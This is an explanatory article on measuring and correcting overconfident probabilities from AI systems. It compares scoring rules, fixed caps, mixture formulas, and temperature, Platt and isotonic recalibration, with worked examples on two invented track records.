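# When to cap, shrink or refit the confidence of overconfident AI systems

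## What overconfidence is and how it is measured

AI systems that answer questions or forecast events often attach a probability to their output, such as a 90% chance that an answer is right or a 3% chance that a central bank will cut interest rates next month. A system is overconfident when its probabilities lie closer to 0 or 1 than the outcomes justify. If it assigns 99% to each of 400 claims, about four should turn out false. If 36 do, people who relied on the 99% figure encountered nine times as many errors as they had reason to expect.

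To correct overconfidence, developers can cap probabilities at a fixed limit, shrink every probability part of the way toward a typical value, fit a correction to past outcomes, or change how they train and question the model. Some systems are underconfident, and their probabilities need to become more extreme. The right choice depends on what the probability refers to and where it is inaccurate.

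### Where the number comes from

A language model writes text in small units called tokens, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Researchers can treat the probabilities of an answer's tokens as a measure of the model's confidence in that answer. They can also ask the model to write down how likely it is to be right. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) compared the two measures for the same answers from five open models. Their token score was the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so that long answers did not score low merely for being long. The score depended heavily on the text placed before the answer. It averaged 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 when the same answers followed the prompt that had originally asked the model for a guess and a probability. Most of the models looked underconfident after the bare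 question, and all of them looked overconfident after the original prompt.

In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to write their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. Each model's three most frequent values made up 78% to 92% of its replies, and the most common single values were 90, 95 and 100. GPT-5.2 was right on 85% of the questions where it wrote 95. Written confidence still contains information that token probabilities don't. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) found that the internal states of Google's Gemma 3 27B explain a good deal of the variation in written confidence that token probabilities leave unexplained. A correction that works for token probabilities may therefore not work for written confidence, and vice versa.

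A forecast's probability refers to an event in the world, not to the quality of an answer. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, define the task as a yes-or-no question, a rule naming the source that will settle it, and a probability that the outcome is yes. One of their questions, dated 1 July 2026, asked whether the first estimate of British GDP growth for the second quarter would exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter. A forecast of 5% on such a question is as confident as one of 95%, whereas confidence in one's own yes-or-no answer has little reason to fall below 50%.

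Confusing a model's confidence in its answer with the probability it gives to "yes" can badly distort a measurement of overconfidence. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) gave five models 300 questions from Kalshi, an American exchange where people trade on the outcomes of events. The prompt asked for a yes or no, then for the probability of yes. GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave a probability under 50% only once, so it was almost certainly reporting confidence in its own answer. Nel treated the numbers as probabilities of yes and found an average gap of 39.5 percentage points between stated and observed rates, the worst of the five models. If the numbers are instead treated as confidence in the answer, they average 80%, while 65% of the answers were right, so the model was still overconfident, but far less so.

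### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the claims are true. If a system is well calibrated, about 70% of the claims it gives a 70% probability are true. Discrimination is how well the stated probabilities separate true claims from false ones. It is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC equals the chance that a randomly drawn true claim has a higher stated probability than a randomly drawn false one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Only the order of the probabilities matters, so any strictly increasing transformation of them leaves the curve unchanged, as Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) note in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*.

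A model can distinguish well between higher-risk and lower-risk patients and still be poorly calibrated. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes two British models of the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, with AUROCs of 0.771 and 0.776. The model with the higher AUROC overestimated risk. At the customary 20% threshold for treatment, it would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, compared with 110 for the other model, which was well calibrated.

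The opposite failure, confidence that is calibrated but uninformative, is easy to produce. If rain falls on three days in ten, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. That 30% is the base rate, the share of similar events that happen. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a language model whose confidence always equals its overall accuracy has no calibration error but gives right and wrong answers the same score.

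Real systems can rank claims fairly well and still assign them poorly calibrated probabilities. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 on biological hypotheses, half of which the data supported. The models ranked the hypotheses with AUROCs of 0.737 and 0.752, but their probabilities were so poorly calibrated that neither model significantly beat a constant forecast of 50% on overall accuracy.

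### Two track records

Two invented records, A and B, make the measures easier to follow. Each contains 1,000 claims with the same stated probabilities.

| Stated probability | Number of claims | True in record A | True in record B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 400 | 364 (91%) | 380 (95%) |
| 90% | 300 | 225 (75%) | 270 (90%) |
| 60% | 300 | 165 (55%) | 180 (60%) |

Record A is overconfident at every level. Record B is overconfident only in its most confident claims, and its 90% and 60% claims come true exactly 90% and 60% of the time.

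### The Brier score and its parts

The commonest overall measure comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed averaging the squared gap between forecast and outcome. For yes-or-no claims the modern form is

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

where N is the number of claims, p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the claim came true and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a constant 50% scores 0.25. (Brier's own version added up the error on both possible outcomes, so it ran from 0 to 2.) The score is strictly proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected result only by stating the probability they actually believe. Brier remarked that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them is "fooling nobody but himself".

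In record A, each false claim at 99% adds 0.99², or 0.9801, to the total, and each true one adds 0.0001. The 400 claims at 99% contribute 35.32, the claims at 90% contribute 63.00 and those at 60% contribute 75.00. Dividing the total of 173.32 by 1,000 gives a Brier score of about 0.1733. Record B's total is 19.64 + 27.00 + 72.00 = 118.64, which gives a score of about 0.1186.

A single figure of this kind mixes several things together. A standard split, which the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973 and which Li, Li and Cong (2026) apply to AI forecasts in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, separates them:

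Brier score = calibration error − resolution + outcome uncertainty

Computing calibration error and resolution starts with grouping the claims by stated probability. Calibration error is the squared gap between each group's stated probability and its observed rate of true claims, averaged over all claims. Resolution is the squared gap between each group's observed rate and the overall base rate, averaged the same way. Higher resolution is better because it means the groups differ more in how often their claims are true. Outcome uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, which the forecaster cannot change.

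| | Record A | Record B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 75.4% | 83.0% |
| Calibration error | 0.01006 | 0.00064 |
| Resolution | 0.02222 | 0.02310 |
| Outcome uncertainty | 0.18548 | 0.14110 |
| Brier score | 0.17332 | 0.11864 |

Record B looks much better than record A, but about four-fifths of its lead comes from outcome uncertainty, because its claims came true more often and that makes a low score easier to get. A correction that just relabels the three groups can remove only calibration error, so even a perfect one would lower record A's score from 0.1733 to 0.1633 and record B's from 0.1186 to 0.1180.

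A forecaster who always states the base rate has no calibration error and no resolution, so their score equals the outcome uncertainty. This makes outcome uncertainty a natural minimum standard. It was 0.216 in the sample of recent prediction-market questions that Li and colleagues used to test most of their models, which is noticeably stricter than the 0.25 a forecaster would score by always saying 50%.

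The split needs groups with enough claims. If every forecast takes a different value, each group holds a single claim and the calibration error equals the Brier score. In that case, analysts lump neighbouring forecasts, and *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) proves that the split is exact only for the lumped forecasts, whose Brier score generally differs from that of the originals.

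### The log score

The log score is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. With the sign reversed so that lower is better, a false claim made with 99% confidence scores 4.61. The score rises to 6.91 at 99.9% and 9.21 at 99.99%, and is infinite at 100%. The Brier score barely changes over the same range, rising from 0.980 at 99% to 0.998 at 99.9% and to its maximum of 1 at 100%.

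If a forecaster gives an event zero probability and it happens, their log score is infinite, however good the rest of their record is. In a comparison of solar flare forecasts, Dimitriadis and colleagues report that the Korean Space Weather Agency had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin (0.184 against 0.193, where lower is better), but its log score was infinite while Dublin's was 0.587. They quote the economist Reinhard Selten, who thought it unacceptable to treat a mistaken zero as "an unforgivable sin". Whether he was right depends on how much harm a mistaken near-certainty does to the person acting on it.

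For Record A, the choice between the Brier score and the log score determines whether the system appears useful. Its Brier score of 0.1733 beats the 0.1855 of a constant base-rate forecast, but its log score of 0.574 is worse than the constant forecast's 0.558, so by the log score its users would do better to ignore the system and quote the base rate. The 36 false claims made at 99% confidence account for 20% of the Brier penalty and 29% of the log penalty. Record B beats its base rate on both scores, with a log score of 0.395 against 0.456.

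### Expected calibration error

Research on language models more often reports expected calibration error (ECE). Claims are grouped into bins by stated probability, and ECE is the average absolute gap between each bin's average stated probability and its observed rate, weighted by the bin's share of the claims. With one bin for each stated value, record A has an ECE of 0.4 × 0.08 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.092, and record B has an ECE of 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.016.

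The ECE depends on how the claims are binned. Ten bins of equal width are usual, which puts the 90% and 99% claims together in the top bin. Suppose that 286 of record B's 300 claims at 90% had come true instead of 270. The top bin would then contain 700 claims, of which 666 were expected to be true and 666 were. The ECE would be zero, although the claims at 99% still failed five times as often as they should. With separate bins for the 90% and 99% claims, the ECE would be 0.032. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) warns that binning can hide opposite errors in this way. The choice of bins matters even more for written confidence, as Dai and Wang observe, because the replies cluster on a few round numbers and a small shift in a boundary can move many claims into another bin.

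*Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) avoids hand-picked bins by using isotonic regression, which fits the observed rates with a curve that never falls as the stated probability rises. The data determine the bins. The two records have only three stated values each, so a plain table of stated against observed rates is enough for them.

### Log-odds and the calibration slope

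Percentages are a poor scale for near-certainty. Going from 98% to 99% halves the chance of being wrong, while going from 50% to 51% barely changes it. Most corrections therefore work on log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)). On this scale 50% is 0, 60% is 0.41, 90% is 2.20 and 99% is 4.60. Probabilities below 50% mirror these, so 1% is −4.60.

Statisticians check calibration on this scale by fitting a straight line:

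log-odds of coming true = intercept + slope × stated log-odds

Perfect calibration gives an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. A slope below 1 means overconfidence. The true log-odds grow more slowly than the stated ones, so forecasts are more overconfident the further they are from 50%. A slope above 1 means that the forecasts are too moderate. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model of coronary artery disease built on 5,677 patients in Europe and America. When researchers tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, the slope was 0.63.

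Record A has a slope of about 0.50 and an intercept of about 0. Halving its stated log-odds turns 99% into 91%, 90% into 75% and 60% into 55%, which are the rates at which its claims came true, so the slope alone describes its overconfidence. Record B's fitted slope of about 0.67 also indicates overconfidence, but two of its three groups need no correction. The fitted line averages a large error in the highest-confidence group with no error in the other two, so a bad slope does not show where the errors are. Van Calster and colleagues caution that even a good slope and intercept do not guarantee good calibration at every level.

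Both systems' 99% claims fail too often. In record A, the developer could respond by halving the log-odds of every claim. In record B, the same change would relabel the 90% claims as 75%, even though nine in ten of them come true. A developer who finds that the 99% claims fail too often therefore still has to decide whether to adjust every probability or only the highest ones.

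## The case for a fixed cap

A fixed cap changes only the highest and lowest probabilities. The developer picks a lower limit L and an upper limit U, and the system replaces any probability beyond a limit with the limit itself:

p′ = min(U, max(L, p))

With limits of 3% and 97%, a forecast of 99.9% becomes 97%, a forecast of 0.2% becomes 3%, and a forecast of 80% doesn't change. Some systems have more than one pair of limits. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a forecasting agent that can take up to ten steps to search for evidence. The limits are 2% and 98% if the agent submits a forecast itself, and 5% and 95% if it times out first.

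### Why developers use caps

A cap needs no past data, so a developer can impose one on a new system's first day. Fitting a correction requires forecasts whose outcomes are known, and a new system has few of those.

A cap is also easy to audit, because anyone with a list of the forecasts can check that none lies outside the limits. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation applies such a limit to claims about software. Its guide for inspectors, *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), gives one failure in 10,000 demands as the best reliability a plant operator can justifiably claim for any single computer-based safety system. Without a robust justification, the operator should claim no better than about three failures in ten demands. The guide limits claims because these systems are usually too complex for traditional methods of reliability assessment. It allows for stronger claims if software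 engineering improves.

Developers also use caps to limit the damage from a single failure. Some confident errors occur because the system misread the question, relied on an out-of-date article or hit a software bug, and have little to do with how hard the question was. *Strategy advice from AI forecasting bot makers* collects 37 answers from entrants in the spring 2026 round of FutureEval, Metaculus's forecasting tournament for AI systems. One entrant lost 90 points because the bot did not know that Metaculus expects forecasters to assume an event has not happened yet. Another blamed a similar confusion about dates for their bot's worst miss, which was almost twice as large as its second worst.

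FutureEval uses a form of log score that compares each forecast with the geometric mean of the competing forecasts, so it penalizes confident errors heavily. Under a 97% cap, the log penalty on one yes-or-no question cannot exceed 3.51. One entrant thought many bots would benefit from capping, but Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best* found no clear relationship between capping and score among 41 bots.

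### When a cap improves the score

Suppose that a system states a probability p above the upper limit U, and that a share q of such claims turn out false. Under the log score, the cap adds a penalty of ln(p/U) to each true claim and removes ln((1−U)/(1−p)) from each false one. It improves the expected score when

q × ln((1−U)/(1−p)) > (1−q) × ln(p/U)

Lowering confidence from 99.9% to 97% raises the log loss by 0.0295 on a true claim and lowers it by 3.40 on a false one. The reduction on one false claim offsets the increase on about 115 true ones, so the cap lowers the average loss if more than about 0.86% of these claims are false.

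The Brier score leads to a simpler rule. The expected score of a claim stated at p is

(p − (1−q))² + q(1−q)

The second term doesn't depend on the confidence the system states, so the better confidence is the one closer to the true success rate, 1−q. The cap helps if that rate is below the midpoint between p and U. If the system states 99.9% and the cap is 97%, the midpoint is 98.45%, so the cap helps only if more than 1.55% of the claims fail.

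| Stated probability, cut to 97% | Failure rate above which the log score improves | Failure rate above which the Brier score improves |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.82% | 2.00% |
| 99.9% | 0.86% | 1.55% |
| 99.99% | 0.53% | 1.505% |
| 100% | 0% | 1.50% |

These thresholds require severe overconfidence. Claims stated at 99.9% must fail almost 9 times as often as they should before a 97% cap improves the log score, and more than 15 times as often before it improves the Brier score. If they fail 0.5% of the time, which is five times as often as they should, the cap makes both scores worse.

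Between the two thresholds, whether the cap helps depends on the scoring rule. For 100 claims made at 99.9% confidence, one of them false, the cap lowers the total log penalty from 7.01 to 6.52 but raises the total Brier penalty from 0.998 to 1.030. A developer who wants to avoid rare disasters could therefore adopt the cap, while one who wants the lowest average squared error could reject it on the same record.

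Contests can favour extreme forecasts even when a cap would improve the expected score. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of someone in 2023 who considers the next American presidential election a coin toss and has to forecast the politics of 2025. If they pick a winner and make all their other forecasts as if that candidate had won, they have an equal chance of an excellent or a terrible score, and a much better chance of first place than calibrated forecasts would give them. A bot without a cap may therefore have won because it took a risk that paid off.

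### The argument from faulty reasoning

The developer of a new system doesn't yet know how often its most confident claims fail. There is still a general reason to expect more failures than the system's own probabilities imply. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, examined scientific reports that give a tiny probability to a catastrophe, such as a particle collider destroying the Earth. A report of this kind gives the probability of the catastrophe on the condition that its own argument is sound. Readers also have to allow for the chance that it isn't:

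P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but its argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. If the argument is flawed, the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The overall risk is then just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

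Engineers who assess software similarly separate a claim from their confidence in it. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) consider an expert who claims a certain failure probability for a system and separately states how likely that claim is to be true. If the expert is 99% sure that the system fails at most once in 10,000 demands, and assumes that it always fails if the claim is wrong, the probability of failure on a given demand could be as high as 1.01%, almost all of it due to the expert's 1% doubt.

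The same formula applies to an AI system's forecast. Let ε be the chance that the reasoning behind the forecast is worthless, and let r be the fallback probability, the one to use if the reasoning tells us nothing. Then

p′ = (1−ε)p + εr

With ε at 5% and r at 50%, a stated probability of 100% becomes 0.95 + 0.025 = 97.5%, and a stated probability of 0% becomes 2.5%. No adjusted probability can fall outside that range, however strong the system's evidence seems. On these assumptions, a cap of 3% to 97% is a reasonable approximation for near-certain forecasts.

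Ord and colleagues argue that a flaw is more likely to have made an extreme estimate too extreme than too moderate, because almost any alternative to an extremely low estimate is higher, and almost any alternative to an extremely high one is lower. Alexander (2010), in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, gives a further reason. Suppose an election model puts the incumbent's chance at 999,999,999 in a billion, and we know nothing else about the race. Only strong information could justify moving so far from 50%. If the model is flawed, its information is weaker than it seemed, so our estimate should move back toward 50%.

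### How good are the premises?

The 97.5% figure assumes a fallback probability r of 50%, which is wrong for many questions. In general, the formula gives a lower limit of εr and an upper limit of 1 − ε(1−r). Alexander notes that incumbents in the American Congress win about 90% of the time. With r at 90% and ε still at 5%, the limits become 4.5% and 99.5%. Even if we have misunderstood how a lottery with a billion players works, we have no reason to think it favours Bob over anyone else, so r for "Bob wins" is still one in a billion and the 2.5% lower limit no longer applies.

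Some failures make a forecast worse than uninformative. For example, a system that misreads "will not exceed" as "will exceed" is likely to be confident in the wrong direction, so r is below 50% for a forecast near 100%. If r were 0%, the upper limit would be 95%.

The value of ε is harder to establish. Ord and colleagues gathered evidence on how often careful people make mistakes. One statistical model estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted under close scrutiny. Hospital studies implied dose errors in about 1% to 2% of drug administrations, and roughly 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had flaws. These figures make a 5% error rate plausible, but an error doesn't always make the reasoning worthless. Most of the flaws in the journal sample were rounding and transcription errors. The safety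 analysis for an American particle collider contained a serious flaw that went unnoticed for five years while the machine ran, yet the corrected analysis put the risk at less than one in a trillion per year.

The weakest premise is that ε is the same for every question. Longer chains of reasoning have more places to fail. Ord and colleagues calculate that an argument of about 30 steps, with a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each, has a 0.3% chance of containing an error. If ten steps of an AI agent's research each had a 0.5% chance of a fatal error, ε would be 4.9%.

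Independent checks reduce ε. If two independent arguments each have a 5% chance of being worthless, there is a 0.25% chance that both are, which raises the upper limit from 97.5% to almost 99.9%. But several runs of one AI system may not be independent. A FutureEval entrant reported that the bot had made the same "very silly assumption" in every one of its supposedly near-independent predictors. ONR is similarly concerned about operators who combine several weak computer systems and claim a large total reduction in risk. It advises crediting such systems together with no better than about one failure in ten demands, partly because common software failures are hard to assess.

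ε can also be different for confident forecasts than for forecasts in general. Suppose that a system's reasoning fails on 2% of all questions, and that half of these failed runs produce a forecast above 99% or below 1%. If a tenth of the sound runs are equally extreme, failed runs make up 9.3% of the extreme forecasts. On easy factual questions, where four-fifths of the sound runs might be extreme, the share would be 1.3%. With r at 50%, the corresponding upper limits are 95.4% and 99.4%. The same failure rate can therefore justify a tight cap for one kind of question and a loose one for another.

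### A cap on the two track records

A 95% cap lowers the 99% claims in records A and B to 95% and leaves the other claims unchanged. The table compares the cap with the mixture formula (ε = 5%, r = 50%) and with a perfect relabelling of the three groups. Lower values are better throughout.

| | Record A, Brier | Record A, log | Record B, Brier | Record B, log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 0.1733 | 0.574 | 0.1186 | 0.395 |
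| 95% cap | 0.1714 | 0.531 | 0.1180 | 0.379 |
| Mixture | 0.1702 | 0.529 | 0.1182 | 0.381 |
| Perfect relabelling | 0.1633 | 0.496 | 0.1180 | 0.379 |

The 95% cap fully corrects record B, because exactly 95% of its 99% claims came true. A developer choosing a limit in advance would be unlikely to pick that number, and a short track record gives little guidance. A 97% cap would have brought record B's Brier score to 0.1182 and record A's to 0.1722.

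On record A, the 95% cap removes only 19% of the calibration error. Two-thirds of that error comes from the 90% claims, which the cap does not change. The cap does better on the log score, where it achieves 55% of the improvement that a perfect relabelling would and makes record A's score better than the 0.558 of a constant base-rate forecast. A user who cares mostly about avoiding confident errors would find the cap worthwhile.

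Tightening the cap to 84% would lower record A's Brier score further, to 0.1684, the lowest possible with a single cap. But 700 of the 1,000 claims would then have the same probability, although those originally stated at 99% came true much more often than those at 90%. The AUROC would fall from 0.717 to 0.665.

### Objections to a cap

A cap erases differences between probabilities beyond its limits. Under a 97% cap, claims stated at 98% and 99.99% are both reported as 97%, although the first should be wrong 200 times as often. Users lose any real information in the system's extreme probabilities.

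Forensic laboratories have a way to limit this loss. They report DNA evidence as a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the results are if a suspect contributed DNA with how probable they are if an unrelated person did. The Scientific Working Group on DNA Analysis Methods (SWGDAM), a body of North American forensic experts, wrote in a draft that there was "no scientific necessity" to cap these ratios. But its *Guidelines for Reporting Likelihood Ratios* (2025) let laboratories adopt a cap as a policy, and recommend setting it no lower than one trillion. Laboratories that do so must keep the uncapped values in the case record, and should make sure nobody thinks an identification becomes certain at the cap. An AI developer can likewise store the original probabilities and tell users that 97% is a limit, since they might otherwise take it for a measured 3% failure rate.

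The mixture formula avoids the problem differently, by keeping every forecast in its original order. With ε at 5% and r at 50%, it turns 99% into 96.55%, 99.9% into 97.41% and 99.99% into 97.49%. But it also changes moderate forecasts, lowering the 90% claims in record B to 88% although they were already correct.

The harm is more serious when extreme probabilities are justified. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate of about one in a billion for the annual chance of a large asteroid impact, which a 3% floor would overstate by a factor of 30 million. A floor can also make forecasts contradict each other. If 100 candidates compete for one post and a system gives each at least a 3% chance, the probabilities add up to at least 300%. Similarly, a 97% cap would make a system understate its confidence in well-established facts, such as that Paris is in France.

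Defenders of a cap can reply that these errors barely affect the usual scores. For a true claim, lowering confidence from 99.9% to 97% adds less than 0.001 to the Brier penalty and about 0.03 to the log penalty. This is a fair answer if the goal is to do well in a forecasting tournament. It doesn't help someone who acts on any risk above 1%, because a 97% cap keeps every reported risk at 3% or higher, so they would act every time.

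A better reply is to let the limits vary. Murphy's agent has tighter limits after a timeout, and ONR accepts stronger reliability claims if the operator can justify them. Another FutureEval entrant started from a base rate for each type of question and capped how far the language model could move the forecast away from it. On the log-odds scale, a limit of 3 units around a base rate of 1% would allow forecasts from 0.05% to 16.9%. A rare event could then keep its low probability without the risk that a single misread article would make it a near-certainty. Such limits need a reliable base rate for each type of question, so they lose some of the simplicity that made the cap attractive.

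Even a developer who rejects a 97% limit has good reason to rule out 0% and 100%. A mistake at either extreme incurs an infinite log penalty, and Yudkowsky points out in *Infinite Certainty* that someone who assigns a probability of 1 can never revise it, whatever they learn. A very loose cap, such as 0.001% to 99.999%, prevents both problems and changes any forecast by at most 0.001 percentage points.

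Changing the limits does not answer the objection that a cap leaves the middle of the range alone. An upper limit low enough to change record A's 90% claims would reduce its 99% claims to the same probability. A developer with enough past cases can instead correct the whole range first and keep the cap as a safeguard. Halving the log-odds of every claim corrects record A at all three levels, and a 97% cap applied afterwards would affect only claims the system originally stated at more than about 99.9%.

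## The case for fitting a correction to past outcomes

Halving every claim's log-odds corrects the probabilities in record A, but nobody could have known that without seeing which claims came true. To fit a correction, a developer gathers past claims with known outcomes, chooses a formula with one or more adjustable numbers, and sets those numbers so that the corrected probabilities match the outcomes as closely as possible.

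The best reason to fit a correction to past outcomes is that the right correction varies widely, even for a single model. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) asked eleven small open models multiple-choice questions and had them state their confidence as a whole number. No standard discount would have suited one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, on both school science questions and TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. It needed almost no correction on the science questions, but the best correction on TruthfulQA divided its log-odds by about nine.

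### Temperature scaling

A classifier or language model gives each possible answer a raw score, or logit, and then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one positive number, T, before that step:

p_k = exp(z_k/T) / Σ exp(z_j/T)

Here z_k is the logit of answer k, and the sum runs over all the possible answers. A T of 1 changes nothing, a larger T brings the probabilities closer together, and a smaller T pushes them further apart. To choose T, a developer

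1. sets aside cases with known answers that played no part in training the model;
2. runs the model on them once and saves the logits;
3. searches for the T that gives the lowest average log loss (the log score with its sign reversed) on those cases;
4. divides the logits of every new case by that T, on the assumption that new cases resemble the old ones.

The correction has to be fitted on held-out cases that the model wasn't trained on. Estienne, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Language Models to Produce Good Class Probabilities for Classification Tasks*, fine-tuned a model on a set of examples and then fitted a correction on the same examples. The correction changed nothing, because the model was already well calibrated on those examples and was overconfident only on unseen cases.

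The search in step 3 is easy. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that the log loss is a smooth, convex function of 1/T, with a single lowest point as long as the model's top answer is wrong in at least one held-out case. At that point, the average loss predicted by the corrected probabilities equals the actual average loss. If the held-out set contains no mistakes, the loss keeps falling as T approaches 0, and the fit would make the model completely certain. This is mainly a danger with small sets, and a developer can prevent it by ruling out values of T below 1.

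Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number, T. This keeps the logits in the same order, so the model's top answer never changes. Mattei and Loureiro show that no other correction that is linear in the logits has this property in all cases. Temperature scaling therefore cannot fix a wrong answer. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) applies it to the saved "yes" and "no" logits of models that judge whether one thing directly causes another. In its results for Gemma-31B, a higher T lowered both the calibration error and the Brier score, but every wrong label stayed wrong and the AUROC barely moved.

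For a yes-or-no claim, dividing the logits by T divides the log-odds by T. Setting T = 2 therefore gives the halving that repairs record A, which is the same as taking the square root of the odds. Odds of 99 to 1 become 9.95 to 1, so 99% becomes about 91%, while 90% and 60% become 75% and 55%. Mattei and Loureiro trace the idea to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 used the same multiplier on the log-odds to test calibration. Cox wrote that the stated probabilities "vary too much" when the multiplier is between 0 and 1.

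### Results on image classifiers

Temperature scaling became popular after *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared it with several more elaborate methods on 19 combinations of a neural network and a dataset. Most of the networks classified images, and the rest classified documents or the sentiment of film reviews. The held-out sets ranged from 872 to 25,000 cases.

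Temperature scaling lowered the ECE in 18 of the 19 combinations. For a 110-layer network that sorted photographs into 100 categories, the ECE fell from 16.53% to 1.26%. The exception was a set of Reuters news articles, where an already low ECE rose from 0.85% to 0.91%.

More flexible corrections often did worse. Matrix scaling computes each new logit as a weighted mixture of all the old ones plus a constant. With 100 categories it has 10,100 adjustable numbers, and Guo and colleagues had only 5,000 held-out photographs to fit them on. The ECE of the 110-layer network rose to 25.49%, higher than with no correction. They concluded that the networks' miscalibration was simple enough for a single number to describe.

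That conclusion was about classifiers that choose from a fixed list of categories. Language models can go wrong in ways that one number does not capture.

### Adding an intercept

Temperature scaling moves all yes-or-no forecasts toward 50% or all of them away from it. Suppose a system assigns a probability of 20% to events that happen 10% of the time and 80% to events that happen 64% of the time. Both forecasts are too high. A temperature above 1 would lower the 80% but raise the 20%, and a temperature below 1 would do the reverse.

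Platt scaling solves this by adding an intercept:

corrected log-odds = a × stated log-odds + b

With a slope a of 1 and an intercept b of −0.81, both forecasts become correct. Statisticians use the same straight line to check calibration, but here we use it to correct the forecasts. Temperature scaling is the special case in which a is 1/T and b is 0. An intercept can also change the system's answer. With the same a and b, a forecast of 55% becomes 35%, which is what we want if the system leans too far toward "yes".

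Estienne and colleagues found that corrections for language models often need the intercept. They asked Llama 3.2, with one billion parameters, to sort texts into categories such as news topics or types of banking query, and computed a probability for each category from the model's token probabilities. On four of their five tasks, these probabilities had a worse log loss than using each category's frequency as its probability for every text. Temperature scaling alone helped much less than a version that also added a constant for each category, probably because the model favoured some category names regardless of the text. After fine-tuning removed this preference, temperature scaling alone worked best, because only overconfidence remained.

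A system that handles several kinds of question may need a separate intercept for each domain. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), which covers mathematical questions, three Platt corrections for Llama-3.1-8B had nearly the same slope (0.53, 0.57 and 0.54), but their intercepts were 0.48, −1.74 and 0.43. Applied on the log-odds scale, the second correction turns 90% confidence into 38%, while the others turn it into about 84% and 83%, so one pooled intercept would have fit none of them well.

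An offset takes fewer cases to estimate than a full correction, because it is a single number. If about 80% of a domain's claims come true, 100 past cases are enough to estimate its offset with a standard error of about 0.25 on the log-odds scale, or four percentage points. But the developer has to group the cases correctly. Among the cases where temperature scaling could work at all, Shen found an average ECE of 0.157 with one temperature overall, 0.155 with one per task, and 0.072 with one for each combination of model and task. A correction borrowed from another model on the same task may therefore be nearly useless.

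### Dropping the straight line

Platt scaling assumes that the best correction is a straight line on the log-odds scale. According to *Large-scale probabilistic predictors with and without guarantees of validity* (2015), the best correction is often far from straight, and a developer with a lot of data does better by learning its shape from the data.

Isotonic regression sorts past claims by stated probability and replaces each stated value with the observed rate. If a higher value has a lower observed rate than the next lower one, the method merges the two. For example, if 8 of 10 claims at 70% came true but only 6 of 10 at 75%, both values become 70%, the rate across all 20 claims. The method can correct any pattern of errors in which more confident claims are more likely to be true.

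Isotonic regression needs far more data than Platt scaling. *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting* (2012) compares the two on boosted decision trees, averaging over eight problems and varying the number of held-out cases from 32 to 8,192. Platt scaling did better with fewer than about 2,000 cases, because isotonic regression is flexible enough to fit the noise in a small sample.

Isotonic regression also discards some of the system's distinctions. In Shen's experiments, it reduced the number of different confidence levels from an average of 20.2 to 5.3, and sometimes to one. If the 20 most confident past claims all came true, it gives new claims with similar confidence a probability of 100%, and the first mistake then incurs an infinite log penalty, so a developer who uses it should also keep a loose cap.

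### Correcting a written percentage

Many commercial models return only text, but developers don't need the logits to correct a model's confidence. Mattei and Loureiro prove that dividing the logits by T gives exactly the same result as dividing the logarithms of the probabilities by T and rescaling the resulting probabilities to add up to 1. If a model writes "90%", a developer can convert it to log-odds of 2.20 and apply any of the methods above.

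*Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models* (2024) warns against feeding written probabilities into the formula without first converting them to estimated logits. Without that conversion, the formula turns 99% into 73% and 60% into 55% even when T is 1, which should leave them unchanged.

Dividing log-odds by T cannot lower a written 100%, because its log-odds are infinite. Since 100 is one of the numbers that models write most often, the developer has to replace it with something lower, and the corrected figure depends on the replacement. With T = 2, replacing it with 99.5% gives a corrected figure of 93.4%, while replacing it with 99.99% gives 99.0%. It is better to treat the 100% replies as a separate group and look up how often they were right.

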